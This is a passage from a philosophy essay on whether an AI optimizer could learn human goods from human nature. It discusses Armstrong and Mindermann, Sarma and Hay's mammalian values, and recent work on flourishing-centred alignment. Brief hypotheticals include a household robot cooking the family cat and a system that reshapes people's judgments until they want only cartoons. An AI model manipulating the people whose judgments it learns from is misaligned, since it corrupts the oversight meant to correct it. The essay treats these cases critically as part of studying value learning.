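They offer this last claim as a conjecture, but another part of the result doesn't depend on it. If we reverse both the wants and the planner in a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, we get an explanation in which she wants the opposite and systematically works against herself. It fits her behaviour just as well and is about as simple. An observer therefore can't use simplicity alone to determine whether the interrogator wants his prisoners to suffer, or wants them to be comfortable but systematically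 acts against that goal.

Nobody has this difficulty with the interrogator. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" about what human beings are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that they didn't get these from observation alone. An AI would need some of these assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

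The result also bears on Hurka's best argument for including rationality in human nature, which is that beliefs and intentions explain so much of what people do. Someone can accept this and still not know which aims people have, because many combinations of aims and errors predict the same actions. Hurka could reply that the best explanation needn't be the shortest, and that we rightly reject the one on which everyone always acts against their own aims. This seems correct, but if we reject that explanation because we already share assumptions about sensible behaviour, then our picture of human nature includes some of our own standards from the start.

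### Starting with mammals

Facts about the species might supply some of the missing assumptions. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) suggest that an AI should begin with a rough guess based on the emotions humans share with other mammals, and refine it by observing people. They base the guess on the work of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems in the mammalian brain: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Sarma and Hay think human values consist roughly of these mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of culture.

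Sarma and Hay illustrate the danger of starting with a bad guess by describing a household robot that cooks the family's cat because it knows the family needs nourishing food but doesn't understand what the cat means to them. A system that began with some idea of care and grief would be less likely to make this mistake. Sarma and Hay also expect a better starting guess to let a system learn from fewer examples. Their follow-up with Adam Safron, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), repeats the point and acknowledges major controversies within the sciences involved.

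Sarma and Hay start from what humans share with other animals, which Aristotle set aside. As a list of candidate goods, the seven systems do well where Hurka's theory is weakest. Play seems to cover Bertie Wooster and his cards, care covers the nurse who holds a patient's hand, and fear and grief give an optimizer some reason to prevent suffering. But the list also includes rage, which Sarma and Hay note can bring feelings of triumph or glory when an animal wins a fight. An optimizer that simply promoted the satisfaction of all seven systems would therefore have a reason to arrange victories, and so to make others lose.

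Sarma and Hay don't propose this. They say that mammalian values are not the same as human values, and they treat the seven systems as a starting point for learning. Used this way, biology might help against the reversed explanations. If we know that mammals generally try to protect their young, we have a reason to reject the theory that parents hate their children and protect them by mistake.

Even here, though, the biology includes an interpretation. Sarma and Hay describe fear as a state that an animal "would prefer not to be in". This is surely true, but it is already a claim about what the animal wants, and on Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, researchers couldn't have learned it from behaviour alone. They may have relied partly on knowing what fear feels like, as anyone would.

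The outcome then depends on how the optimizer refines its initial values. Sarma and Hay imagine an AI that begins with mammalian values and then studies all of human literature, film and online news, which contain a great deal about both revenge and regret for it. They hope that more understanding will often reveal agreement beneath apparent conflict. For example, if one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, they may find that one likes spices, the other likes noodles, and Thai food suits them both. Some conflicts can be resolved this way, but if two people each want to outrank the other, no outcome can satisfy both.

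### Making flourishing the aim

More recent work on AI makes flourishing an explicit aim, mostly without asking an optimizer to derive it from human nature. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, argues that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has concentrated on preventing harm, and that developers should also build systems that help people flourish. It counts perfectionism as one of four families of theories of well-being, alongside hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, and recommends not choosing between them. It holds that developing virtues helps people achieve meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness.

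Using our powers more fully often makes us happier too, and then the choice of theory hardly matters. But a system advising Angela the diplomat would need some view about how to weigh her happiness against the fuller use of her powers. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that people and communities should decide for themselves which conception of flourishing a system promotes. They warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximize, and they think a system with hidden values could easily become paternalistic. They distinguish their approach from Yudkowsky's because they don't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint.

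Anyone who wants to measure flourishing still has to say what it includes. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), based on research directed by the company Gloo, assesses how well AI models support flourishing, and adopts Tyler VanderWeele's definition of it as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good". This may be true, but it can't help anyone select the aspects, because deciding whether fire-making belongs on the list requires deciding whether it is good. Laukkonen and colleagues cite VanderWeele for a more definite list: health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. This list omits fire-making and hostility, but it also omits knowledge, so a system that optimized hard for those five things would promote learning only where it served one of them.

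### Letting people correct the list

The best defense of an optimizer that starts from human nature is that it could derive a first list of goods from the study of human beings and then ask people what they think of the list. They would tell it that making fires isn't worthwhile for its own sake and that the list omits friendship. It could learn from their arguments as well as their verdicts, and it could keep asking as its resources grew.

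This would probably work much better than either deriving a list from biology or inferring one from behaviour. But the system would have to ask about the list itself as well as the results. In the fire example, someone who looked only at results would see nothing wrong until the budget passed 50 hours. The system would also have to avoid shaping the judgments it was learning from. If it had already altered people to care only about cartoons, they would be entirely happy with a list that contained nothing else.

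However, human nature would no longer determine which goods are selected. A system that followed people's judgment would remove hostility to outsiders from the list even if it met the original criterion. Yudkowsky would not object, since he relies on human nature only to supply the people who judge.

A perfectionist can reply that people's judgments are only evidence of which capacities are central, and that a capacity is good to develop because it is central. Nothing the system does could refute this. But a list theorist can explain the same success by saying that people are fairly good at recognising knowledge and friendship as goods.

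One could test whether facts about human nature change which goods a system finds by building two systems that learn from the same people and giving only one of them those facts. If both reached the same list, the facts would only have made the learning faster, as Sarma and Hay expect a better starting guess to do. If the system with the facts reached a different list, and people who understood both preferred its list, those people would have learned something about their good from facts about human nature. The retired accountant who takes up swimming because she remembers that she is an animal would be a small example.
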